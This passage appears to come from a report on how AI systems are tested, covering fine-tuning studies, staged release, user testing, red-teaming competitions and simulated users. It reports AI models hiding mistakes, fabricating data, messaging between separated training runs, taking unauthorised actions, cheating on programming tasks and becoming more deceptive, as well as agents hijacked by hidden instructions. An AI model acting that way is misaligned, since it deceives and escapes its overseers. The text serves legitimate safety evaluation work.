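Emergent misalignment varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, they calculate the shift as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

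A rise from 50% to 59% is a shift of 0.18. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, had the smallest average shifts. The problem may be fading, but the fine-tuning method left parts of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, which might explain its result, and Gemma-4-31B still had a shift of 0.425 in deception. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the differences between models are less certain than they look. Ministral also lost some of its general ability, which may account for part of its large shift.

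The usual test for emergent misalignment consists of eight questions from the original study. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on one set of incorrect mathematics also produced a rate of 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31. The eight questions indicated the overall size of the change fairly well but were much less informative about which behaviours had changed. In 68% of the pairs of models with identical scores, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

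Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. On a broader set of tests, though, some behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similarly rapid recovery in a smaller model trained on risky financial advice. The model recovered after only 40 examples of safe advice and then seemed to resist further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. The result shows how easily an irrelevant feature of the data can make a fix look better than it is, though GPT-4o's recovery was not necessarily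 an artefact too, since the model and data were different. Domingues and colleagues cite other work in which some fixes only hid the problem. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

### OpenAI's six reports

In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will investigate and disclose such cases. Constantin (2026) notes in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs. The behaviour included hiding mistakes, making up missing data and exchanging messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate. Some of the models took actions that nobody had authorised, as in the UK AI Security Institute's test that July.

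Training may not be the only cause of the recent incidents with AI agents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts say basic precautions could have prevented many of them. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked some security controls and that its models had advanced faster than it expected.

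OpenAI discovered the six cases during training or evaluation, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior and vows to track it more closely*. The company's own checks therefore caught some unplanned behaviour before it reached the public. An analyst quoted in the article points out that the reporting process is internal and voluntary, so the six cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs or how much of it the checks miss.

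### Can developers test for each side effect once they know about it?

Now that developers know about sycophancy, they can write a test for it, and another for malicious answers that appear after narrow fine-tuning. Conventional programmers do the same with bugs, and their regression tests grow more useful every year. If the number of possible side effects is small, developers will eventually have a test for nearly all of them.

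Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how far along that list a developer has got. Suppose the shop's supplier has recorded 20 side effects from past updates. They belong to 14 kinds, 11 of which have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next side effect will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of side effects:

11 / 20 = 55%

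If the same few kinds of side effect kept recurring, this share would fall and the supplier could trust its tests more. The estimate assumes that future side effects come from the same source as past ones, an assumption that new training methods and more capable models weaken. The count also omits side effects that nobody noticed.

A test for a known side effect can also miss a variation of it, as the eight standard questions did with the insecure-code models. Wang and colleagues found another example in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. The model scored 0% on their main test for misalignment but had become more deceptive and more likely to undermine human oversight.

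Adding tests also leads to more false alarms. With 200 tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an update that changes nothing will set off ten alarms on average. To keep the risk of any false alarm across all the tests to about 5%, the supplier has to cut the risk for each test by a factor of 200, to 0.025%. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% then takes about 500 runs of each version per test instead of 200. This is practical for automated tests, but much less so if people have to judge the answers.

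Looking inside a model may reveal some side effects that ordinary tests miss. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" pattern while studying a different problem, and it was more active in the cheating model. Its activity also rose when only 5% of a training set was bad, before any malicious answers appeared in their tests. A developer could use such a pattern as an early warning. But the researchers confirmed its importance by measuring misbehaviour they already knew about, and they say they do not know how well the method would work without that knowledge.

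Developers can also look for unknown side effects in ordinary conversations. In January 2026 OpenAI described a method in which a reasoning model reads users' conversations for signs that an answer did not help, including signs that users may not be aware of giving. Developers do not have to specify the failure beforehand. However, the method works only after people have used the model, and it would have had difficulty detecting GPT-4o's sycophancy because many of the people GPT-4o flattered were pleased with its answers.

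## Iterative design, from prototype to staged release

When a team learns of a failure from its users, it can use iterative design to decide what to change. The team builds a version, watches people use it, revises it and starts again. Xu and other human-centred AI researchers count this among their remedies for unexpected machine behaviour.

Retraining on feedback differs from iterative design because it changes the model's weights without anyone reconsidering the design. The shop could retrain its damage checker every month on the photographs that customers disputed. But if the team watches a few customers photograph their mugs, it may notice the white tablecloths and change the returns page to ask for a dark background, which retraining could not do. Retraining can also make a model worse, as training on the thumbs ratings probably did with GPT-4o.

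### Designing before anyone knows what the system can do

A designer can test a checkout page with paper sketches, because the finished program will do what the sketches show. Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) argue in *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design* that this works less well for AI, because designers are uncertain what the system will be able to do and how well, and because its outputs may be too varied to sketch. The uncertainty is greatest at the start and shrinks once a working system exists, so designers have to decide whether a system is worth building when they know least about what it can do.

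Yang and colleagues sort systems into four levels of difficulty. A Level 1 system, such as a face detector or the damage checker, learns from a self-contained dataset and gives a small, fixed set of outputs. A Level 4 system, such as a search engine or a news feed, keeps learning after release and gives open-ended outputs. Yang and colleagues found no particular obstacles to prototyping at Level 1. At Level 4, performance changes as people use the system, so an early prototype is a poor guide to later behaviour. Simulators that follow fixed rules can stand in for systems at Levels 1 and 2, but not at Levels 3 and 4.

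Yang's dissertation, *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020), likewise concludes that current design methods are most effective at Level 1 and least effective at Level 4. The four levels are drawn from earlier research and the researchers' own design work and teaching, and have not been tested experimentally. If the levels are right, iterative design helps least with evolving behaviour, which is half of what its advocates want it to address. For example, someone who tries a refund agent for an hour starts with an agent whose memory is empty, so they may not see how its behaviour changes as its memory fills.

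### When a person plays the machine

Designers can put off building a model by having someone imitate it. In a Wizard of Oz study, participants use what looks like a working system while a hidden team member, the wizard, supplies the outputs. A customer could upload a photograph of a mug, and an employee could reply "damaged" or "sound". Within a day the shop would know whether customers understand the page.

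It would learn much less about how they react to machine errors, because the employee can see the crack. Wizards could make mistakes on purpose, but they rarely do. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, cite Riek's finding that only 3.7% of Wizard of Oz studies of human-robot interaction included deliberate errors.

Jansen and Colombo built a web tool for adding errors and tried it on ten design students, all of whom had used machine learning in a project. Each student played the image recogniser in a smart kitchen counter. A video showed 12 ingredients going into bowls, and after each one the student chose a label and a confidence score. If the ingredient was oats, the student could answer correctly or pick one of four errors:

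- "flour", which is similar
- "carrots", which is unrelated (a "wild" error)
- "cinnamon", as if the system had looked at the wrong part of the picture
- no answer at all

The students could see their running score and aimed for 50% accuracy on the first showing and 70% on the second. They averaged 59% and 69%. Their wrong answers were mostly similar ingredients and hardly ever unrelated ones, which several said felt unnatural to choose. They mislabelled coconut oil 85% of the time, compared with 32% for the other ingredients, and one said they had never used it. They also gave correct answers higher confidence scores and expected the system to be less confident when it was wrong, but a real model may label a carrot as a strawberry with almost complete confidence.

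Jansen and Colombo's study was small, with ten students watching a video, and they call the results preliminary. But even people who had trained models themselves simulated the mistakes a person would make rather than a model's. A product team that relied on such simulations would see customers forgive errors more readily than they will when they use the real model.

Wizards can also be slow and inconsistent. For *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024), researchers interviewed 20 people who had run such studies. Nine mentioned delays while the wizard worked out a reply, and some worried that wizards answered the same question differently for different participants. One interviewee suggested giving the wizard a single well-defined task and letting software add the errors and delays. In the shop's study, the employee would give the true verdicts and a program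 would reverse, say, 8% of them.

The team won't know the right percentage before it has a model, but it can try several. Jansen and Colombo point out that 80% accuracy may be fine for recommending films but unacceptable for diagnosing skin conditions, and a team can find out which case applies to its product before paying for training. Random reversals cannot imitate the way real errors cluster, however. If the checker fails on white mugs, one customer with a white tea set will get four wrong verdicts in a row.

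### How designers and engineers exchange faulty outputs

A prototype that uses a real model shows the mistakes the model makes, but designers and engineers have to work on it together. In conventional projects they can mostly work separately, with designers specifying what users will see and engineers building it. For *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022), Subramonyam, Im and colleagues interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations and found that this division of work was failing. One engineer recalled thinking of a detailed design document, "This is garbage." A designer described having to ask to attend the session where experts labelled the training data, although those labels would shape what users saw.

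Teams that coped shared rough material that each side would normally keep to itself. Designers passed on raw videos and notes from user tests and invited engineers to watch the sessions. Engineers gave designers spreadsheets of model outputs, sketches of the interface annotated with what the software was doing at each point, and controls for adjusting the model. Stanford HAI's *In Human-Centered AI, the Boundaries Between UX and Software Roles Are Evolving* (2022) describes the recordings as a source of examples of faulty behaviour for the next round of design. Recordings suit learning systems well because they show the conditions in which a failure occurred, such as the tablecloth, whereas a complaint like "The checker got my mug wrong" gives an engineer nothing to look up in the code.

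Some interviewees described what changed in such rounds. A designer had asked for ten facial expressions that users could make to control a product. Testing showed that the model could not reliably recognise three of them, so the engineer offered two others that it could detect. Another engineer built 20 prototypes of an image search, comparing each week's new algorithm with the best so far until one remained. A third team first showed doctors their patients' risks as percentages, which could confuse people, and then as high, medium or low, which got a better response.

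Engineers in the interviews also said they tried to get clean data and removed outliers to improve the model's performance. If the shop's engineers threw out the dim and blurred photographs, the held-out score would rise, but the model's failures on such photographs would not show up until release.

Subramonyam and colleagues conclude that successful teams delay their specifications and settle them gradually as prototypes improve. This can conflict with testing, which needs a specification to test against. A team can do both if it keeps the design open while prototyping and then writes down the passing scores before the final evaluation. The study relies on participants' memories of their own projects, and the researchers recruited them through alumni and personal referrals. It describes how teams worked but does not count errors with and without these practices.

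### The damage checker from first sketch to full release

The shop starts with what customers need, which is a decision within a minute, at home in the evening, using whatever table they have. The training set therefore needs images taken in dim kitchens, on patterned cloths and with shaky hands. The staff who handle disputed refunds should help decide what counts as damage.

The next step is a prototype with deliberate errors. Suppose it shows that customers whose cracked mugs are called "sound" give up because the page offers no way to object. The shop can fix this in the interface. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) condensed 168 recommendations from research and industry into 18 guidelines, several of them about what should happen when a system is wrong. Users should be able to dismiss or correct its output easily. The system should do less when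 it is unsure and let users find out why it acted as it did. The shop could present the verdict as a suggestion, add a button that sends the photograph to an employee, and omit the verdict when the estimated chance of damage is between 30% and 70%. Other guidelines advise designers to limit disruptive updates and tell users about new capabilities.

Forty-nine design practitioners checked the guidelines against 20 products and judged how relevant and clear the guidelines were. Their judgements are not evidence that following the guidelines reduces errors, and most of the guidelines would not be expected to do so. A button for objecting makes an output deviation less harmful to the customer, but no less frequent. It also gives the shop a record of disputed verdicts, which it would otherwise not have. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* warns against using the list as a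 simple checklist, since designers sometimes have to trade one guideline off against another.

Ordinary tests come next, and they are as useful here as in any other software. Engineers check that no photograph appears in both the training and test sets, that every label is present, and that the refund code pays the right amount. For language models, Zhou recommends running such tests on the input filters, the code that assembles prompts and the code that processes answers, with every code change. All five assumptions hold well enough for these parts.

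Then the shop releases the checker in stages:

1. **Release gate.** Before training the final version, the shop sets conditions for releasing it, such as 95% on fresh photographs, 90% on white tablecloths and a pass on every regression case. Zhou advises deciding beforehand what each failure leads to, whether a blocked release, a further review or an incident response, and separating the people who build the system from those who judge it.

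2. **Shadow deployment.** The checker judges real returns, but staff decide as before and the software only records where the two disagree. Customers run no risk. The shop still doesn't learn how they respond to a verdict.

3. **Volunteers.** A small group opts in, much as OpenAI has promised for some of its models.

4. **Gradual rollout.** The checker handles 1% of returns for a week, then 10%, then all of them, with a rule for stopping that the shop wrote in advance.

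5. **Monitoring.** Staff track disputes and overturned verdicts. For a chatbot, Zhou would add refusal rates and changes in what people ask, and would rerun some of the tests on the live system.

6. **Rollback.** If the rule for stopping applies, the shop restores the previous version, which it has kept ready.

7. **Regression set.** The photographs behind each incident join the cases that every later version must pass. Zhou proposes the same for attacks discovered by red teams, people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

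How much do the stages catch? Suppose the shop handles 14,000 returns a week, and the volunteers send in 50. The table gives the chance that at least one return at each stage runs into a given fault:

| Stage | Returns | Fault affecting 1 in 50 | Fault affecting 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 1% for a week | 140 | 94% | 13% |
| 10% for a week | 1,400 | over 99.9% | 75% |
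| Everyone for a week | 14,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the shop released to everyone at once and took a week to react, the common fault would affect about 280 customers, compared with about three at the 1% stage. The rare fault has an 83% chance of not appearing in either of the first two stages.

A fault that appears can also go unrecognised, so the stopping rule has to be numerical. Suppose staff normally overturn 2% of verdicts, and the shop decides to pause if they overturn eight or more of the 140 verdicts at the 1% stage. If the overturn rate is still 2%, the shop will pause less than 1% of the time. If the rate has jumped to 8%, it will pause 88% of the time. If the rate has only doubled, to 4%, it will pause about one time in five, and will probably have to wait for the 10% stage to detect the change.

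The damage checker is easy to roll back because its behaviour is stored in a file. An agent that keeps notes is harder to restore. The shop can bring back last month's weights and prompt, but unless it also saved last month's memory, the agent will keep using what it has learned since. Rollback also doesn't reopen refund claims that the faulty version refused.

### Testing standards in 2025 and 2026

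ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 is a series of standards for conventional software testing. In November 2025, ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, a technical specification that applies the series to AI. Testers following it start from the risks of the system and of its development and maintenance, and choose test methods to match. Where the older series already covers a method, the specification adds detail on using it for AI. The specification evidently treats conventional testing as something to build on, whereas the human-centred researchers find it unsuited to learning systems.

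The ISO/IEC 42119 series is unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026), which covers verification and validation by formal methods, simulation and evaluation, was still a draft in February 2026. The part most relevant to chatbots, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, is at an earlier stage. It will cover systems that answer text prompts with text, including how to red-team them and interpret the results. In *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), the certification company SGS presents the series as a companion to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation.

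Zhou's framework shows more clearly what a risk-based approach means from day to day. It has separate tests for six risks: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, leaks of private data, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. For an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software, testers plant invented names and record numbers in its documents, then try to get the assistant to reveal them. They also ask it for a diagnosis, which it should refuse to give. After a change, they rerun the regression set and look for broken requirements rather than changed wording. The riskiest functions get the most tests. The framework is one engineer's proposal, based on the literature and work on a single product, and no regulator requires the framework itself. The FDA's change plans for medical devices are narrower, but a manufacturer that has one must follow it.

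### Do the rounds reduce unexpected outputs?

The evidence above comes from interviews, practitioners' opinions, ten students and a proposal, and it does not measure whether repeated rounds with users reduce unexpected outputs. A direct test would give several teams the same feature to build, have half of them go through repeated rounds with users, and count every finished system's unexpected outputs on the same new requests. The works above do not report such a comparison.

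The remaining evidence comes from case reports, and it is mixed. User studies before release did not prevent Tay's failure, and a small trial did not stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but rolling that update back limited the damage to days. Published cases are also a skewed sample, because companies write up updates that went wrong in public but rarely those they stopped at a 1% rollout.

Repeated fixing can fit a system only to the failures its makers have already seen. Suppose ten kinds of failure each affect 1 return in 1,000, and 1,000 rarer kinds each affect 1 in 100,000. Each group spoils 1% of returns. Ten fixes cut the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but halving it again takes 500 more, and each rare failure turns up only about once in seven weeks. Meanwhile, the checker passes its whole regression set. Changing the design can do better than fixing cases one by one. For example, asking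 for a dark background might remove dozens of rare failures at once, including some that nobody has seen.

Fixes also cause failures. In the earlier example of a chatbot update, 60 corrected answers came with 40 newly broken ones, or two-thirds of a new error per correction. If that ratio held, clearing 100 errors would take 100 + 67 + 44 + …, which adds up to 100 / (1 − 2/3) = 300 corrections. If each correction broke one answer on average, the work would never end. A team should track this ratio in each round, because the number of fixes alone doesn't show whether the system is improving.

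The last objection is ethical. Staged release makes some members of the public part of the test, and those at the 1% stage usually don't know it. The woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe had not volunteered. Releasing to everyone at once would expose more people to the same faults, so the objection is weaker against staged release itself than against starting it too early or without asking people. If a shop's system wrongly refuses a refund for a mug, the shop can pay it later and apologise. But rolling back a device that screens for eye disease can't help a patient it has already wrongly sent home. Its manufacturer therefore has good reason to keep it in shadow deployment, with doctors making the decisions, for much longer than a shop would.

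## Testing with users

User testing means observing or measuring people outside the development team as they use a system, to find faults. A company can do it before release with invited participants, or afterwards with customers. Unlike a test suite, users enter things the designers did not think of and have their own views about what counts as a bad result.

### What a test suite leaves out

A language model that does well when tested alone can do much worse when people use it. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. Given the full text, three language models from 2024 named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Then 1,298 people in the UK worked through the scenarios. Some consulted one of the three models, and the rest used whatever they normally would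 at home, usually a search engine or a health website. People who consulted a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people without one did better.

The conversations explain part of the loss. The researchers read 30 of them closely, and in 16 the person's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, so people also passed over correct suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. A test that supplies the whole scenario in one message cannot reveal these problems. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition while the people using it scored below 20%.

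Users can also disagree with expert graders about what went wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the same applications with fixed prompts, with red teaming and with people using them normally. NIST (2025) gives example risk scores, out of ten, for a chatbot that was supposed to discuss television series without spoilers. The chatbot scored 2.29 with fixed prompts and 4.29 in normal use. For normal use, experts who read the conversations scored the risk at 3.58, while the score from users' answers was 5.00.

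A meal planner had the opposite pattern, scoring 6.30 with fixed prompts and 2.80 in normal use. One of the fixed prompts asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", a request few cooks are likely to make. The scores combine answers to different questions, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, a team that used only fixed prompts would have worried too little about spoilers, by its users' standards, and perhaps too much about the meal planner.

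### Four kinds of user test

| Method | What people do | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability session | A few people attempt a task while the team watches | Common faults, and why people get stuck | Rare faults and the effects of long use |
| A/B test | Customers use one of two versions, and the company compares their behaviour | Small differences in average behaviour | Reasons, rare faults and any harm the company does not measure |
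| Public red teaming | Members of the public try to provoke failures | Failures that someone can cause on purpose | How often failures happen in ordinary use |
| User-led audit | People choose what to examine and report what they think is harmful | Harms that the developers had not considered | Harms that no participant recognises |

A/B tests can miss a rare fault even when they involve enormous numbers of people, because they compare averages. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers normally complain. If, after an update, the system wrongly refuses a refund to one customer in 1,000 and all of these customers complain, the rate rises to 2.1%. The shop would need about 315,000 customers on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. An employee who read the complaints might notice the new kind of complaint much sooner.

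### How many users does it take?

If a problem affects a share p of users, and n users try the system independently, the chance that at least one of them encounters it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In 1993 Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer found that a single user encountered an average of 31% of the usability problems in the projects they studied. At that rate, five users have an 84% chance of finding a given problem, which is the basis for the common advice to test with five people. The advice works much less well for rarer problems:

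| Share of users affected | 5 users | 50 users | 3,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 95% |

Testing with five users is enough to discover that customers cannot find an upload button, but there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five will encounter a fault that affects one customer in 1,000. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 users, by the rule of three.

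The formula gives the chance that somebody encounters a fault, which is higher than the chance that somebody reports it. A customer who gets a wrong but plausible answer about a refund deadline may believe it. If only one in four affected users notices the fault, the shop needs about 12,000 users instead of 3,000.

Choosing the right people can greatly reduce the number of testers needed. Suppose 1% of the shop's customers use a screen reader, and the chatbot fails for one in ten of them. The fault affects one customer in 1,000 overall, so a random sample would again have to include about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of finding it. If the shop recruits only screen-reader users, it needs 29. But the shop has to suspect that this group might have trouble, and if its volunteers include no screen-reader users, none of them will encounter the fault, however many take part.

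### Testing the person and the model together

In conventional software, integration testing checks whether separately built parts work together. Chen, Schnabel and colleagues (2022), in *HINT*, treat the user as one of the parts. In their framework, developed largely at Microsoft Research, testers recruit people online to do realistic tasks with a prototype over several sessions, and vary the quality of its AI on a set schedule. They record how well people do, how much they rely on the AI and what they think of it. Offline tests don't involve users, and A/B tests need a finished product and expose customers to its failures, so the framework is meant to give developers evidence about users earlier.

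The researchers tried it on two email features, a search tool and a detector that flagged messages about events. They ran eight tests with 50 people each and used the data from 313 of the 400. Everyone did two sessions without AI and then four with it.

At its best, 80% of the messages the detector flagged were about events, and it found 80% of all such messages. At its worst, both figures were 50%. People relied on the detector less when it got worse halfway through, but showed no similar response when it got better. One participant said, "It was wrong so often I just ignored it." With the search tool, people could easily see whether the right message was at the top, and they responded to changes in both directions, a difference that a single session could not have shown.

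Another test compared a steady search tool with an erratic one. The steady tool usually ranked the right message about third, while the erratic one ranked it first for some searches and about tenth for others. The erratic tool had the better average, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen it. But people were about equally accurate with both tools, and they opened more messages with the erratic one.

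Each test had only about 40 usable participants, and two of the groups differed in skill before using any AI. The researchers also discarded people who failed all six search tasks, which removes careless workers but may also remove confused users, whom a tester would want to hear from. Because the researchers set the AI's error rates, the trials measured people's reactions to known faults and could not reveal unknown ones.

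Both features were prototypes, so the findings did not change any product. Thirteen practitioners read the results and made hypothetical launch decisions, and nine of them said they would use the framework in their own work.

### Audits that users lead

Users sometimes test a system without being asked, by detecting and investigating harmful behaviour during ordinary use. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) calls this "everyday algorithm auditing" and argues that users can find problems that organised audits miss. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) says this can happen because some harmful behaviour arises, or becomes recognisable as harmful, only in situations that expert auditors did not anticipate.

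In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces. They posted tall pictures with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and the preview kept showing McConnell. They then ran what testers call invariance tests, swapping the men's positions and the colours of their ties, and got the same result.

Twitter replied that it had tested the cropping model for bias before release and found none. Its later study found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and an 8% difference in favour of women over men. In May 2021 Twitter began showing ordinary photographs uncropped in its phone apps, so users' findings changed the system in this case. It helped that anyone could repeat the experiment and that the results were public. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund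 by an agent sees only that decision and may have no way to compare it with anyone else's.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website to help people make such comparisons. It shows the results of two prompts side by side, gives examples of possible harms and lists the topics that other people have already examined. Users who find a problem fill in a report explaining what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom. In the main study, 45 students at an American university used the site to examine Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and wrote 164 reports. One student thought the pictures for "Pakistani people" looked fine until seeing that those for "Indian people" were of much better quality. Comparisons like this appeared in 74% of the reports.

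Ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI at work reviewed the reports and considered them useful. They were judging audits of a product they did not work on, and Deng and colleagues do not report any change to Stable Diffusion. Dozens of the reports were also hard to interpret. The audit took more work than the number of reports suggests, because the students tried an average of five sets of prompts for each one they submitted. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) propose sharing this work with AI agents, which would suggest prompts, point out possible failures and draft reports for a human auditor.

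### Public red teaming

Red teams of experts can overlook failures that other people would find. In public red teaming, an organiser invites anyone to try to provoke failures, often for points or prizes. *Reality Check* (2025) explains that participants need no expertise in attacking systems, because the aim is to find real-world failures and unintended uses that experts may not consider. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) add that a company's own red team may lack diversity and tends to look for the kinds of harm the developer has already defined.

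In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute let the public attack 22 language models acting as agents. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts to cause 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, of which 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. This rate does not predict how often customers would see such behaviour, because the participants were trying to cause it and competing for $171,800 in prizes. The figures also do not show whether the developers then fixed the models.

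Gray Swan hosted another competition in which over 400 people tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as emails and websites. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports over 250,000 attempts. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 leading models tested. Attacks that beat more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, so a developer can learn from attacks on other companies' products.

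Participants can sometimes expose failures without behaving like attackers. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked people from across Asia to question four models as ordinary users would and look for cultural bias. Fifty-four experts took part in person and over 300 people joined online. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports 1,335 successful attempts to elicit bias in the half-day challenge, 86.1% of which needed only one message. Questions that sounded complimentary, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well.

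In January 2026 IMDA held a second exercise for over 80 invited experts, who tried to extract secret information from simulated applications. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) notes that the same prompt sometimes revealed a secret and sometimes did not. A developer who checks a red teamer's finding by trying the prompt only once may therefore wrongly dismiss it.

There is much less evidence about repairs than about failures. IMDA planned to turn the results of its first exercise into benchmarks, and CAISI will use the competition data to improve its evaluations, but neither describes a fix to any of the models. A two-day exercise in Virginia in October 2024 found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. The US government never published the results, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*), so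 developers who did not take part could not learn from them.

### Why users' reactions can mislead

People may prefer answers that harm them later, which was a weakness of the A/B tests of GPT-4o's flattering update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, describes two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so a company choosing between the chatbots by user ratings would have picked the flattering one. The experiments measured intentions, so they do not show whether any relationships suffered.

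Short trials miss effects that build up over weeks or months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The doctors may have become less attentive when they had no AI to help them. This was an observational study of 1,443 patients, so something else could have caused the drop, but neither an afternoon's usability session nor the six sessions in the email study could have detected it.

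Volunteers often differ from the people a system affects most. Deng and colleagues asked their student auditors to label the groups that each problem affected. Of the 205 labels, 69% referred to race or gender, and no report combined disability with education. They also recruited 84 online workers to check the reports. In a few cases, the whole research team understood the harm but most of the workers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that the students who wrote these reports belonged to marginalised groups that had few members among the workers. A company that kept only the reports most workers understood would have discarded these.

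Language can exclude people in the same way. In IMDA's first exercise, 69.4% of the successful attempts used a regional language instead of English. The participants' own language skills partly explain the figure, but a company that recruited only English speakers would have seen none of those failures.

### Can models play the users?

Testing with thousands of people is expensive. At the email study's base rate of $5 per participant, 3,000 people would cost at least $15,000. A language model can simulate 3,000 customers at any hour and repeat the test after every update. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes earlier tools that simulate people using web pages, including one that runs A/B tests with simulated users and can detect improvements in a page's design. If simulated users behaved like real ones, they would make rare faults much cheaper to find.

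Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested whether models playing customers behave like people. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from tau-bench and compared them with 31 simulators. On a scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information early and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

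The simulators did better at estimating how often an agent would succeed. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates at each level. When GPT-4o played the customer, the rates differed from those with human customers by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The rates for separate groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points, so GPT-4o predicted success rates nearly as well as another group of people did. Simulators were much worse at judging quality. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

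Simulated users also represent some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran tau-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were the poorest substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks, overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, and produced different failures from tests with real users. A team that used simulated users to decide what to fix first could therefore work on the wrong problems.

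In the medical experiment, Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with under 34.5% for people. The simulation did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. The researchers ran ten simulated patients through each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 of them, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

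This uniformity undermines the argument for running many simulated users. The discovery formula holds only if each user is an independent trial, and if ten simulated patients nearly always do the same thing, running all ten reveals little more than running one. A developer can give them different personalities and circumstances, but has to think of the differences that matter. Real users are valuable partly because they differ in ways that nobody had to think of in advance.

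These comparisons mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may imitate people better. The human participants were also playing a part, since the patients were not ill and the customers had not lost money. Real customers might differ from the simulators even more. The shop can still use simulated customers to catch obvious failures after each update, provided it also runs some of the same tasks with people to measure the difference. If simulated customers succeed on 90% of those tasks and people on 70%, passing an 80% threshold in simulation is not enough to justify releasing an agent.

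## Participation in data collection and training

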